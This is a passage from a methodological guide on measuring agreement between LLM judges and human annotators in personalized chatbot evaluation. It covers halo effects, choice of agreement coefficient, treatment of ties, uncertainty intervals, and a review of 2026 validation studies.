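Comparing raters helps to separate a real link between two dimensions from a halo effect. Suppose one annotator's clarity verdicts correlate at 0.70 with their own workflow verdicts, but at only 0.30 with another annotator's workflow verdicts. If clear responses really were that much easier to use, the second correlation should also be high. The gap suggests that something particular to the first annotator, such as a general liking for certain responses, affects both sets of verdicts. The same calculation works for an LLM judge. It will miss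 a halo that both raters share, for instance if both favor responses with a friendly opening.

Planted pairs can reveal a shared halo effect. Researchers take one response, change only its greeting from formal to friendly, and ask for all seven verdicts on both versions. The tone verdict should change, but if the workflow fit verdict changes too, the raters are letting one quality influence another. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) notes that such edits need careful design and are difficult to make for some dimensions. It also cites earlier work on summaries in which LLM scores for one dimension tracked human scores for a different dimension more closely than human scores for the same dimension. At a minimum, a judge's clarity verdicts should agree more with people's clarity verdicts than with their tone verdicts.

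The best recent measurements come from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), scores on different traits of the same essay correlated at 0.48 to 0.79 for LLM judges and at 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human raters. Most of this correlation reflected real differences in ability, because good writers tend to do well on several traits. The study therefore also calculated residual halo, the correlation that remains after a statistical model accounts for these differences.

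| | LLM judges, median (range) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, every judge had less residual halo than the human rater with more of it. This is some reassurance that LLM judges are no worse than people, but the result depends heavily on the method. Another calculation in the same study, which didn't put the judges and the human raters in a single model, gave the human raters of set 7 almost no halo (0.00 to 0.07) and the judges an average of 0.26. Findings from essay scores also may not carry over to choices between two chatbot responses.

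The coding study provides indirect evidence against an extreme halo, in which annotators copy their overall preference onto every dimension. If they had done this, they would have agreed on the dimensions almost as often as they did overall (94% of the time on original prompts), but they agreed on only 54.5% of dimension verdicts. A weaker halo is still possible, especially on persona consistency, where any two annotators who both named a winner named the same one.

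A common precaution is to have the judge assess one dimension at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main runs, citing research on halo effects in human ratings dating back to 1920. Separate calls cost more, but they prevent one verdict from influencing the next. A judge can still form the same overall impression in each call, so the correlations between dimension ratings are still worth checking.

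Annotators can't forget a response between questions, but researchers can vary the order of the dimensions and ask half the annotators for their overall preference first. Itzhak and colleagues asked for it last. If verdicts on the dimensions match the overall preference more closely when it comes first, a halo effect is a likely reason.

### When the dimensions and the overall preference disagree

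A weighted sum of a person's verdicts on each dimension can pick a different winner than that person does. In this invented example for the Beginner Student persona, response A is a working function with a three-line explanation, and response B is a warm, patient walkthrough that fills three screens. The weights are the ones Itzhak and colleagues gave the persona.

| Quality dimension | Weight | Annotator | Judge |
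|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5 | B wins | B wins |
| Anthropomorphism | 5 | B wins | A wins |
| Context awareness | 4 | tie | tie |
| Persona consistency | 4 | tie | tie |
| Workflow fit | 2 | A wins | A wins |
| Cognitive load | 1 | A wins | A wins |
| Tone/style fit | 1 | B wins | B wins |
| Weighted result | | B wins, 11 to 3 | A wins, 8 to 6 |

The annotator prefers A overall because the student would give up on B before finishing it. The formula can't reflect this because cognitive load counts for one point whether B is slightly tiring or unreadable, and B gets points for friendliness under both tone and anthropomorphism.

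The judge's weighted result matches the annotator's stated preference only because the judge disagrees with the annotator on one dimension. If it had copied all seven of the annotator's verdicts, the formula would have given the wrong winner. Agreement on the dimensions therefore doesn't validate the overall result, or vice versa.

A study that uses both should compare the judge's dimension verdicts with the annotators', and the judge's final winner with the annotators' stated preference. It should also apply the formula to each annotator's own dimension verdicts and count how often the result matches that annotator's stated preference. This check involves no LLM, so a poor result means the weights or the list of dimensions are at fault. It requires no extra annotation if annotators have already given both kinds of verdict, as they did in the coding study.

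### Redefining, merging or dropping a dimension

When annotators disagree about a dimension in a pilot, the researchers should ask them why before changing anything. If one annotator counted a long explanation as clear and another counted it as cluttered, the definition needs rewriting. The researchers should then test the new version on fresh items, because annotators who have just discussed an item will agree on it regardless of the definition.

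Merging two dimensions makes sense when they nearly always get the same verdict and one annotator's verdicts on the first predict another annotator's verdicts on both equally well. Similar definitions aren't enough to justify it: clarity and cognitive load sound alike, but in the coding study the model that did better on one often did worse on the other, so merging them would have hidden a real trade-off. Merging tone with anthropomorphism would have added noise to the one dimension people agreed on.

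Researchers should drop a dimension if people still disagree on its ratings after it is rewritten and nobody needs it for a decision. Anthropomorphism is the obvious candidate for single-turn coding answers. If researchers drop it, they should also remove it from the weighted formula and report whether any model's ranking changes.

If real beginners state their own preferences and disagree about how chatty a reply should be, the definition may be fine and the users may simply want different things. Dropping the dimension would hide that difference, so it is better to report how many prefer each kind of reply and not treat either preference as the correct one for the judge to match.

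Frequent ties aren't a reason to drop a dimension, because the two models may just be similar in that respect. A few pairs chosen to differ on the dimension would show whether people can recognize it. If people agree with each other on a dimension but the judge doesn't match them, people should keep rating it.

Researchers should make these decisions from the pilot, before they see how well the judge does. Otherwise they may be tempted to drop the dimensions the judge gets wrong, which raises the reported agreement without improving the judge.

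## Calculating and reporting agreement

To calculate agreement between the judge and human annotators, researchers have to decide how to correct for chance, how to handle ties and whom to compare the judge with. These decisions can change the result a great deal even when the judge stays the same.

### From labels to counts

The data are easiest to handle with one row per verdict, recording the item, persona, prompt type, model pair, rater, quality dimension (or "overall") and label. Annotators saw the responses as A and B in varying order, so researchers use the key to replace each A or B with the name of the model that wrote the response. They then pair the labels on each item. An item with two annotators and one judge gives one human–human pair and two human–judge pairs.

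Counting how often each combination of labels occurs gives a table like the 20-item example used earlier to explain κ. Every coefficient below comes from these counts, so a study that publishes them lets readers calculate any statistic it left out.

### Choosing a coefficient

Cohen's κ suits two fixed raters who labelled the same items, such as a judge and one annotator. It is a poor fit when a pool of annotators split the items, because "rater 1" is then not the same person for every item.

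Fleiss's κ suits a panel in which every item has the same number of labels, even if different people supplied them. It starts with the share of rater pairs that agree on each item:

P(item) = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of raters and n_c is the number who chose label c. If three raters label an item A, A and "tie", one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so the item scores 1/3. The observed agreement, Po, is the average of these scores over all items. Chance agreement is Pe = Σ p_c², where p_c is label c's share of all the labels. The rest of the formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

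Krippendorff's α works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Krippendorff's α is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the disagreement between labels on the same item and De is the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled across all the items. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) prefers α to Fleiss's κ partly because α allows items to have different numbers of labels. α can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses this for scores from 1 to 5, where 1 against 5 is a bigger disagreement than 4 against 5. When no labels are missing and all disagreements count equally, α and Fleiss's κ are nearly identical, so *DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports only Fleiss's κ.

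Gwet's AC1 has the same form as κ but a different estimate of chance, in which K is the number of possible labels:

Pe = Σ p_c(1 − p_c) / (K − 1)

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this estimate can never exceed 0.5. It falls as one label becomes more common, whereas the estimate in κ rises.

The last column of this table applies all four to the earlier 20-item example, where raw agreement was 75%.

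| Coefficient | Suitable for | Basis for chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's κ | Two raters who labelled the same items | Each rater's own label shares | 0.60 |
| Fleiss's κ | A panel with equal numbers of labels per item | Label shares pooled over raters | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's α | A panel with missing labels, or labels on a scale | Pooled shares, with a small-sample correction | 0.61 |
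| Gwet's AC1 | A second look at very uneven labels | Pooled shares, falling as one label dominates | 0.64 |

The labels in that example are fairly evenly distributed, so the choice of coefficient hardly matters. A study that compares human–human with human–judge agreement should use the same coefficient for both.

### When one label dominates

Suppose an annotator and a judge compare models X and Y on 100 items, with no ties, and agree on 84.

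| | Labels split 50/50 | Both raters choose X 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose X | 42 | 82 |
| Both choose Y | 42 | 2 |
| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement in κ | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low κ the kappa paradox, and many researchers treat it as a fault in κ. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which evaluates legal search, shows that α falls in the same way and therefore recommends one of Gwet's coefficients. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, reports a Fleiss's κ of 0.35 and a Randolph's κ of 0.65 for the same set of human annotations. Randolph's κ sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, regardless of how often annotators used each one.

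But the low κ in the right-hand column is informative. Each rater chose Y ten times, but they both chose it on only two items, compared with one expected by chance. A judge that always chose X would agree with this annotator on 90 items, six more than the real judge. That judge would be useless, yet its AC1 would be 0.89, compared with a κ of 0. In a persona study, the exceptions are often the interesting items, such as the few where a beginner is better off with the terse model. AC1 is therefore a poor choice for the main agreement figure, though there is no harm in reporting it alongside κ.

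Switching coefficients also makes the usual verbal labels misleading. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* gives an example from psychiatric diagnosis in which the same ratings have a κ of 0.565, conventionally "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial" on the same scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using that scale for AC1.

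*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) replaces κ with AC1 and PABAK because its human labels are very uneven. Its PABAK values are twice the raw agreement minus one (92% becomes 0.84), so they add no information beyond raw agreement. It is more useful to report raw agreement, κ, how often each rater used each label, and agreement on the rarer label, which is two out of ten in the example.

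**κ also depends on how researchers code the verdicts.** The two columns in the table could describe the same 100 items. If researchers code each verdict by model, as X or Y, they get the right-hand column. If they leave the verdicts as A and B, with each model shown first half the time, the 82 shared votes for X become 41 for A and 41 for B. The two shared votes for Y become one for A and one for B, which gives the left-hand column and a κ of 0.68.

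Both κ values are correct. The higher one, from labels coded by position, compares the raters with people guessing blindly between two positions, and the lower one, from labels coded by model, compares them with people who already know which model usually wins. Researchers should code labels by model to find out whether a judge can identify the items on which the usual winner loses.

Pooling personas can hide the same problem. Suppose the raters choose X for 90% of the developer items and Y for 90% of the beginner items, and agree on 84% of each. κ is 0.11 within each persona but 0.68 for the two combined. The pooled κ shows that the raters associate the same model with each persona, but they could do that without reading individual answers. Itzhak and colleagues report a κ of 0.78 for original prompts across both personas. Their LLM judges strongly preferred GPT-4o for the beginner and GPT-5.1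 for the developer, so some of that κ may come from these overall preferences rather than from agreement on individual answers.

Uneven labels also affect comparisons between model pairs. The LLM judges used by Itzhak and colleagues agreed on 85% of comparisons between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, with a κ of 0.38. For Gemini-3 Pro and Gemma-3 4B, they agreed on 82%, but κ was higher, at 0.49, probably because these two models were more evenly matched on the original prompts, which lowered chance agreement.

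### Counting ties

Researchers can treat ties as a third label, exclude them from the calculation or give them half credit. Under half credit, two raters get one point when they choose the same label, half a point when only one chooses a tie, and zero when they choose opposite winners. The chance-corrected version of half credit is linearly weighted κ, with the labels ordered A, tie, B. These are the results for the 20-item example, in which the annotator chose five ties and the judge four.

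| Treatment of ties | Agreement | κ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third label | 15 of 20 (75%) | 0.60 | Do they agree on whether there is a winner, and which? |
| Drop items that either rater called a tie | 12 of 14 (86%) | 0.69 | When both name a winner, is it the same one? |
| Drop items the annotator called a tie | 12 of 15 (80%) | 0.59 | When the annotator sees a winner, does the judge find it? |
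| Half credit | 16.5 of 20 (82.5%) | 0.61 | How far apart are the verdicts, if a tie is halfway? |

Counting ties as a third label is the best default because it keeps every item and rewards a judge for recognizing that two responses serve the persona equally well. Excluding ties makes sense if only the winner matters, for instance when a company will pick one model regardless. Giving ties half credit suits studies that use the verdicts to calculate win rates. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use half credit in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* to measure how often two scores rank a pair of models in the same order.

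The treatment of ties affects win rates as well as agreement. In an expert comparison of writing quality, the system tested by Yang and colleagues won 12 of 24 verdicts and tied two. They report this both as 50.0% of all verdicts and as 54.5% of the 22 with a winner. Counting each tie as half a win would give 54.2%.

If the agreement score excludes ties, a judge can improve its score by calling a tie on hard items. A judge that names ten correct winners and calls the other 90 items ties would score 100%. Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this when they told judges to ignore citations and other signs of careful sourcing. As the instructions got stricter, the judges stopped favouring the worse answer for its citations but began calling ties on pairs that differed in quality.

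Whether the judge's ties were mistakes depends on the human labels. In one set of 100 pairs, both annotators preferred the more complete answer in 91, so a tie usually meant the judge had missed something. In another set, where the answers differed less, both annotators preferred the more specific answer only once, so a tie was reasonable.

Reporting each rater's tie rate helps readers spot a judge that declares ties too often or never does. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, reports tie rates for this reason and notes that differences in how judges use ties change both raw and chance-corrected agreement. If a judge's ties include items where it picked different winners in the two response orders, those items should be counted separately because they show inconsistency, not a judgment that the responses are equal.

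Raw agreement and κ are comparable only if they treat ties the same way. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on chatbot comparisons labelled by experts and found that 85% agreement corresponded to a κ of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but ties probably explain much of it, because their agreement figure leaves out items that people called ties, while κ seems to include them. With three evenly used labels, chance agreement is only a third, so 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.78, and a κ of 0.48 would correspond to about 65% agreement on all items. Their advice to report κ beside raw agreement is still good, as long as both cover the same items.

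### Individual annotators or a majority vote

Comparing the judge with each annotator separately shows how well it matches a typical reader, while comparing it with their majority vote shows how well it matches the view most of them share. Agreement with the majority vote is usually higher, because voting cancels out some of the individual annotators' mistakes.

Suppose every item has an obvious answer, and the judge and three annotators each give it 80% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them agree on 68% of items. The majority of the three annotators gives the obvious answer 89.6% of the time, so the judge agrees with the majority on about 74% of items. The judge is exactly as accurate as each annotator in this example, but comparing its 74% with the human–human figure of 68% would make it look better.

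Huang and colleagues compared their LLM judges with the majority of five experts and report that agreement fell within the range between pairs of experts. For scientific validity, the judge's κ with the majority was 0.82, and κ between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The judge's agreement therefore equalled that of the least agreeing pair, even though a majority is easier to match than a single person. A fairer comparison would also measure each expert against the majority of the others.

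A majority vote also treats a 3–0 split the same as a 2–1 split, and with three possible labels there may be no majority. Other ways of combining labels favor one answer. *Tiny Moves* (2026) counts an error as present only if both of its annotators flagged it, so a judge loses credit for flagging an error that only one of them flagged. It also calculates α between the two annotators and between each annotator and the judge, so readers can see the individual results behind the combined label.

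Persona studies should first report the judge's agreement with each annotator, because readers can reasonably differ about what suits a persona. If there are three or more annotators, the judge's agreement with the majority vote is a useful addition, along with the share of items on which the annotators were unanimous.

### Why human–human agreement belongs beside it

A human–judge κ of 0.60 is disappointing if two people reach 0.90 on the same items, but about as good as anyone could expect if they reach 0.62. In some fields, people disagree widely. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 23 graders marked 15 German law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average. Nagl and colleagues therefore collected three blind reviews of each answer and asked whether their judge differed from the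 reviewers more than the reviewers differed from one another.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, used six annotators in three pairs, with each pair labelling its own 30 responses. Partners agreed on 88.9% of the 90 responses (κ = 0.76), and the LLM judge agreed with individual annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons (κ = 0.71). Each response supplied one human–human comparison, so all responses counted equally in the human baseline.

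Discussion between annotators can make this comparison unfair to the judge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared LLMs with three human coders on texts from 14 political science studies. The coders did not discuss difficult texts, because discussion could have produced shared rules that the LLMs were not given. If annotators in a persona study agree that "beginner" means someone in their first month, the judge's instructions should include that definition.

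Yang and colleagues replaced one member of their human panel with an LLM judge. The labels were A, B or tie, and the figures are Fleiss's κ for the whole panel.

| Panel | Fleiss's κ |
|---|---|
| All human | 0.658 |
| One human replaced by the LLM judge | 0.640 |
| One human replaced by random labels | 0.246 |

Replacing a human annotator with the judge barely changed the panel's agreement, while replacing one with random labels lowered it a lot. This is good evidence that the judge's labels shared information with the human labels. But panel-wide agreement dilutes the effect of a replacement, because it also includes pairs made up only of the remaining humans. In a panel of three, the replacement is in two of the three pairs, so a random rater removes about two-thirds of the agreement beyond chance. In a panel of ten, it is in nine of 45 pairs, so even random labels would remove only about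 a fifth. The pairwise results are easier to interpret. The average κ was 0.646 between the judge and a human, and 0.696 between two humans.

Random labels are also a weak baseline, because a judge that ignored the persona and chose the generally better answer would easily outperform them. A persona study should therefore run the same replacement with a no-persona judge, and with a rule that always picks the model people usually prefer for that persona. Formal tests of whether a judge can replace an annotator also rely on comparisons with other people's labels, so they require the same data.

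### How uncertain the figures are

Agreement measured on a few items can differ a lot from what the judge would achieve on many. For a simple percentage, the Wilson interval is a good way to show this. With p as the observed agreement, n as the number of items and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Agreement on 20 of 22 items is 91%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 72% to 97%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 79% to 103%. With 182 of 200 items, also 91%, the Wilson interval narrows to about 86% to 94%. Even perfect agreement in a small sample leaves the true rate uncertain. The LLM judges in the human study by Itzhak and colleagues agreed on all ten personalized items, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

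The interval formula assumes that the observations are independent. Seven dimension verdicts on each of 22 items make 154 verdicts, but an annotator who misreads one response may get several of its dimensions wrong. If agreement on one dimension of an item correlates at 0.5 with agreement on another, the 154 verdicts carry about as much information as 154 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) ≈ 38 independent ones. An interval based on 154 would be about half as wide as it should be.

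A bootstrap gives an interval without a guess at the correlation. Researchers draw 22 items at random from the 22, allowing repeats, and keep all the labels on each item together. They calculate agreement or κ for this sample, then repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Zhao and colleagues resample whole response pairs 2,000 times, but use Wilson intervals for percentages close to 0 or 100. That is sensible, because a bootstrap of ten perfect agreements would give 100% every time and make the result look certain.

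Resampling should use the largest unit within which verdicts depend on each other. Huang and colleagues had 9,279 comparisons between models but only 118 scientific tasks, so they resampled tasks. In a persona study, one programming problem may appear under two personas and in both original and personalized form, and all those versions should be resampled together.

Resampling items shows how the result might change with other items but the same annotators. To cover other annotators too, researchers can resample people as well as items, leaving out any comparison of a person with themselves. With only six annotators, even this gives a crude estimate. A simpler check is to repeat the calculation six times, leaving out one person each time. Reports should include any large change this reveals, such as agreement moving from 85% to 70% when one annotator is left out.

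Human–judge and human–human agreement are best compared by calculating the difference between them within each resample. Both figures depend on the same items, so an unusually hard sample lowers them together, and separate intervals would not show this.

### Fifteen comparisons from one item

The number of comparisons can be misleading. In the human study by Itzhak and colleagues, one calibration item appears to have supplied 15 of the 24 human–human comparisons on personalized prompts. They don't report this, but their other figures make it fairly clear.

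The three pairs of LLM judges made 30 comparisons on personalized prompts, so there were ten items. Each regular item gave one human–human comparison and each calibration item gave 15. The total of 24 human–human comparisons therefore matches nine regular items and one calibration item (9 + 15). With no calibration items the total would be 10, and with two it would be 38.

The human–judge count confirms this. Nine items with two human labels each and one item with six give 24 labels. Comparing each label with three judges gives 72 comparisons, as the paper reports.

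The calibration item can dominate the average. If the six annotators split evenly between A, B and tie on it, three of its 15 pairs agree. If the annotators also agreed on seven of the nine regular items, the total would be 10 of 24, or 42%, close to the 40% that Itzhak and colleagues report as an average over pairs of annotators. Weighting each item equally would give 72%. This example is hypothetical, but annotators could have agreed on most personalized items and still produced roughly the published figure.

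The average κ is even less informative. All 15 pairs of annotators share the calibration item, but at most nine pairs also share one of the nine regular items, so at least six pairs have only one item in common. With so few items, κ can take only a few values.

| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 100% | undefined (0/0) |
| A | B | 0% | 0 |
| A, A | A, A | 100% | undefined (0/0) |
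| A, B | A, B | 100% | 1 |
| A, A | A, B | 50% | 0 |
| A, B | A, tie | 50% | 0.33 |
| A, B | B, A | 0% | −1 |

Two people who agree perfectly can get a κ of 1 or an undefined κ, depending on whether their items had different winners. The average κ also depends on whether the software skips undefined values or replaces them with 0 or 1. The published mean of −0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.58 across pairs, is about what this calculation produces, and it is very weak evidence of whether people agreed. A single α for all the labels would avoid averaging these unstable values. It would still be imprecise with ten items, and researchers should also calculate it without the calibration item.

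### Fixing the measure in advance

In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) used LLM judges to mark each of 15 kinds of information as absent, partial or present in reports on disasters. The project plan required a judge's agreement with human labels on 100 items to reach 0.7, but didn't specify which statistic to use. Kumar then labelled the items without seeing the judges' verdicts.

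| Judge | Raw agreement | Linearly weighted κ | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.790 | 0.627 | 0.592 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.828 | 0.668 | 0.617 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.856 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.910 | 0.806 | 0.799 |
| Judges reaching 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

With the same sentence in the plan, four judges could therefore pass, or two, or one. Kumar discloses that the scoring code written before annotation used raw agreement while some notes from the same period named κ, and reports both. A less careful researcher could have picked the statistic by which their preferred judge passed, without readers knowing.

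Besides naming the statistic, the plan should say how to count unusable verdicts. Qwen3.8-Flash gave no usable verdict on ten of the 100 items, and its score excludes them. Counting them as disagreements would lower its raw agreement from 86% to 77%. The plan should also say whether the estimate itself or the lower end of its interval must reach the threshold. A rough 95% interval for Gemini's κ, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.67 to 0.92, so even the best judge might fail the stricter rule.

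The rule should also apply to the kind of text the judge will assess. GPT-5.6 Luna had a κ of 0.762 on reports written by professionals but only 0.470 on those written by models. Similarly, an acceptable average in a persona study could hide that the judge agrees well with annotators on the developer persona but poorly on the beginner persona.

### What to report

The next table is an example of how to report the main results. It uses an invented study of 200 items, each labelled by two annotators, with labels coded by model. Each human–judge row pools 400 comparisons, and brackets give 95% intervals from resampling items.

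| Comparison | Agreement, ties as a third label | κ | Agreement when both name a winner | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator and annotator | 74% (68–80%) | 0.56 (0.46–0.66) | 132 of 152 (87%) | Annotators: 16% |
| Annotator and persona-conditioned judge | 72% (67–77%) | 0.51 (0.42–0.60) | 272 of 320 (85%) | Judge: 8% |
| Annotator and no-persona judge | 55% (49–61%) | 0.22 (0.12–0.32) | 208 of 308 (68%) | Judge: 10% |
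| Annotator and "always choose model X" | 54% (48–59%) | 0 | 214 of 336 (64%) | Rule: 0% |

This table shows that the judge's agreement is close to a second annotator's, that the persona makes a large difference, and that the judge calls half as many ties as people do. Smaller tables should repeat the rows for each persona, model pair, prompt type and quality dimension, with the number of items in each. If there are three or more annotators, another row can compare the judge with their majority.

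A short checklist covers the rest:

1. Before seeing the judge's labels, write down the main statistic, the treatment of ties and missing verdicts, the human reference and any threshold.
2. Code labels by model, and publish the full table of label counts.
3. Report raw agreement and κ or α for the same items, within each persona as well as overall.
4. Give tie rates for people and for the judge, and results with and without ties.
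5. Show human–human agreement beside human–judge agreement, using the same coefficient and the same items.
6. Compare the judge with individual annotators, and say so clearly wherever a figure uses a majority vote.
7. State the number of items and annotators, not just the number of comparisons, and report calibration items separately.
8. Calculate intervals by resampling whole items, and check how much the result depends on any one annotator.

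## Why published studies report very different agreement

Validation studies of personalized judging published in 2026 report anywhere from very little to almost perfect agreement with people. In *Personalized RewardBench*, a judge and human annotators preferred the same response in 97.5% of pairs. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, the best judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.38 with people's. The judges had very different tasks, so these results don't conflict.

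### Three studies with high agreement

For each question in *Personalized RewardBench*, an LLM wrote one response that covered a list of points the user wanted and another that avoided them. People and an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, scored both responses against the list from 0 to 1. People gave the first kind of response an average of 0.97 and the second 0.12, a wider gap than the judge's 0.86 and 0.39.

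People preferred the response that followed the list in 2,827 of the 2,830 pairs and called the other three ties. A rule that always chose that response would agree with people 99.9% of the time, compared with 97.5% for the judge. With verdicts coded by which response followed the list, the published counts give a κ of 0.03. The same verdicts would give about 0.95 if they were coded by position, with A and B in random order. The judge's 97.5% agreement shows that it can detect when a response follows a list, which is what the researchers needed it for. But because people never preferred the other response, the study can't show whether the judge would agree with them when they did.

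The annotators also helped shape the pairs. Each pair went to one of five annotators, and when an annotator criticized a response, an LLM rewrote it to address the criticism. The first round of rewriting covered 156 pairs and the second covered 26. The rewriting makes the benchmark cleaner, but it also removes some pairs on which people and the judge might have disagreed.

URS Bench is a collection of questions that real people have asked chatbots. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, nine computer science graduate students were given a user profile and chose which of two responses to a question was "more personalized and useful". The judge agreed with their majority vote on 90.14% of pairs (κ = 0.80). The students made 419 individual judgements, but there must have been fewer pairs, since no whole number out of 419 gives 90.14%. The judge may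 have agreed on 128 of 142 pairs, with about three student judgements per pair. The 95% Wilson interval would then be 84% to 94%.

The responses came from two small models, before and after fine-tuning on personalized answers. In the main evaluation, the same judge gave one of the models, Qwen3-8B, an average of 5.59 out of 10 before fine-tuning and 7.27 after. If many pairs compared a response from before fine-tuning with one from after, the later response may have been better for any user. A judge that wasn't given the persona would have shown how often that happened.

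*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone on a user's behalf. A request such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" leaves out the restaurant, the time and the number of guests. The agent has to find the restaurant in the user's history and ask the user about the rest. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, then gives a pass or fail on each criterion, such as whether the agent booked the right restaurant.

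Two annotators checked 50 runs each, and the judge agreed with them on 95.7% of criteria (κ = 0.89). This was much easier than predicting a preference because the judge had the user's true profile and the intended answers. All the tasks also concerned a single invented user, Jordan Avery. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports a weighted κ of 0.87 on a similar task, in which GPT-4.1 and two annotators scored the severity of defined errors under the same guidelines.

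### *Re-Centering Humans*: real conversations, modest agreement

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* starts from 550 conversations that 50 real users had with a chatbot. It splits personalization into three steps, each checked by three annotators hired from Prolific.

The first step was to extract facts about the user, such as "user is a Java developer". Annotators rejected or doubted these facts more often when they came from real conversations than from synthetic ones, with a difference of 22%. Just over half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralizations. For example, an LLM inferred from one translation request that a user was learning French.

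The second step was to decide which facts should affect the response to a new prompt. The annotators and five LLMs labelled 3,969 combinations of a fact and a prompt. The average κ was 0.43 between two people, 0.60 between two LLMs and 0.30 between a person and an LLM. (The researchers had picked these annotators after a pilot partly because they agreed with one another reasonably well, so 0.43 may be slightly high for people in general.)

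Much of the disagreement between people and LLMs comes from LLMs marking more facts as relevant. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts, while the LLMs marked 40–60%. Suppose a person marks 20% of the facts, and an LLM marks all of those plus another 30% of the total. They agree on 70% of the facts, but chance agreement is 50%, so κ is only 0.40.

Most of the actual errors were of this kind. The LLMs found 82–98% of the facts that most annotators considered relevant, but more than 60% of the facts they marked were not among these. One small model counted "the user is a creative individual" as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they defined a fact as relevant if it would affect the response in any way. Training the small model on the human labels raised its F1 score from 0.42 to 0.64, so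 it could learn at least part of the human standard.

In the third step, the five LLMs wrote personalized responses using only the facts that most annotators had marked as relevant. For each fact, the annotators compared the personalized response with a generic one and rated their preference from 1 (strongly generic) to 5 (strongly personalized). They rated 54.6% of the personalized responses as equal to or worse than the generic ones. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalization, so personalizing the responses made little difference overall.

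The same five LLMs also acted as judges, and all of them rated the personalized responses higher than people did.

| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with people's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

Llama, an open-weight model, had the highest correlation, although the researchers write that the proprietary judges, Claude and GPT, did better than the open-weight ones. Llama also overrated personalization the most. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error, because adding one point to every rating would leave the correlation unchanged. A study that uses a judge to decide whether personalization is worthwhile should therefore also compare average ratings.

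These were third-person annotators, so the results don't show whether they or the judges are closer to the users.

### Rewarding responses for mentioning the user

The ratings are inflated partly because some judges give higher scores to responses that explicitly mention the persona, even though such a response might begin "Given your interest in machine learning" and then continue exactly as it would for anyone else.

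*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* tested this by comparing each judge's average rating for responses that explicitly mentioned a relevant fact with its average for responses that didn't. Several open-weight judges rated the explicit responses significantly higher. Explicit mention made little difference to ratings from people, who rated those responses 0.03 points higher, or from GPT-5.4, which rated them 0.07 points lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower, so it also departed from human preferences, but in the opposite direction from the open-weight judges.

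Responses that mention the user may differ from the others in other ways, such as length. But people rated the same responses and had almost no preference, so the open-weight judges were reacting to something people didn't value. The more often a model mentioned facts about the user in its own responses, the more it rewarded such mentions as a judge (Spearman correlation 0.90). With five models, this means the two rankings were identical except for one swap between neighbours. The correlation is suggestive, but a sixth model could weaken it considerably.

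In a more direct experiment, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told Qwen3.5-27B to answer 100 prompts as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about any user. A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then rated how personalized the responses were on a ten-point scale. When the judge had no information about the user either, the average rating rose from 1.90 for ordinary responses to 8.89 for those with fake familiarity. The judge's rating of overall quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46.

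Giving the judge a persona to check against helped a great deal. The average was then 0.81 for ordinary responses and 1.78 for the fake ones. The rating still more than doubled, but it stayed very low. (Averages below 1 are odd on a scale that supposedly starts at 1, so these two figures are best treated as rough.)

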